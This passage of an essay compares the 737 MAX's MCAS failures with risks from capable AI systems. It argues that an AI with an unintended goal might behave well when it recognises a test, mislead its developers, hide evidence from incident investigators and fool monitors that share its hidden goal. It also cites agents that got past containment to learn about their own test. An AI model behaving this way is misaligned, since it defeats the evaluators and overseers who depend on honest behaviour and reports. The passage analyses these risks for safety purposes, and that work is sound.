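MCAS had no aims. It moved the stabilizer whenever its conditions were met, and would have done so the same way in a test as on a passenger flight. People weakened the barriers around MCAS, and the software played no part in this.

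Unlike the 737 MAX, a capable AI system might work against its own safeguards. If training gave it a goal that its developers did not intend, it might be able to get round several safeguards that stood in the way. It could behave well when it recognised a test, mislead its developers about its actions, or hide evidence from the people investigating an incident. The safeguards it defeated would correspond to the MAX's hazard analysis, the information given to pilots and the response to the first crash. The AI system itself would then be the common cause of all three failures, and the MAX case has no common cause of that kind.

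This cause would need different remedies. Evaluators with a separate employer would resist pressure from managers, but a system that behaved differently under test could still deceive them. Ending competition between developers would not remove the danger either, since a company with no rivals could build such a system. But competition could increase the danger by leading companies to deploy systems before they had learned to detect the behaviour.

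Failure targets would also mean less for an AI system that misbehaved only when it was likely to succeed. A target of one in 10 million assumes that failures are roughly random, so that engineers can estimate how often a vane breaks and use that rate to calculate the overall risk. The AI system would not fail at a steady rate, so millions of tests without a failure might reveal little.

The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence that the concern is real, since OpenAI's agents got past containment to learn about their own test. But an outside evaluator could still reconstruct much of what they did, so they were far from being able to fool their developers, their evaluators and the government all at once.

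AI could also strengthen the barriers, for instance by reading far more of a system's activity than human staff could. Jones's advice to avoid identical backups applies here, because a copy of a model used to monitor the original may have the same hidden goal.
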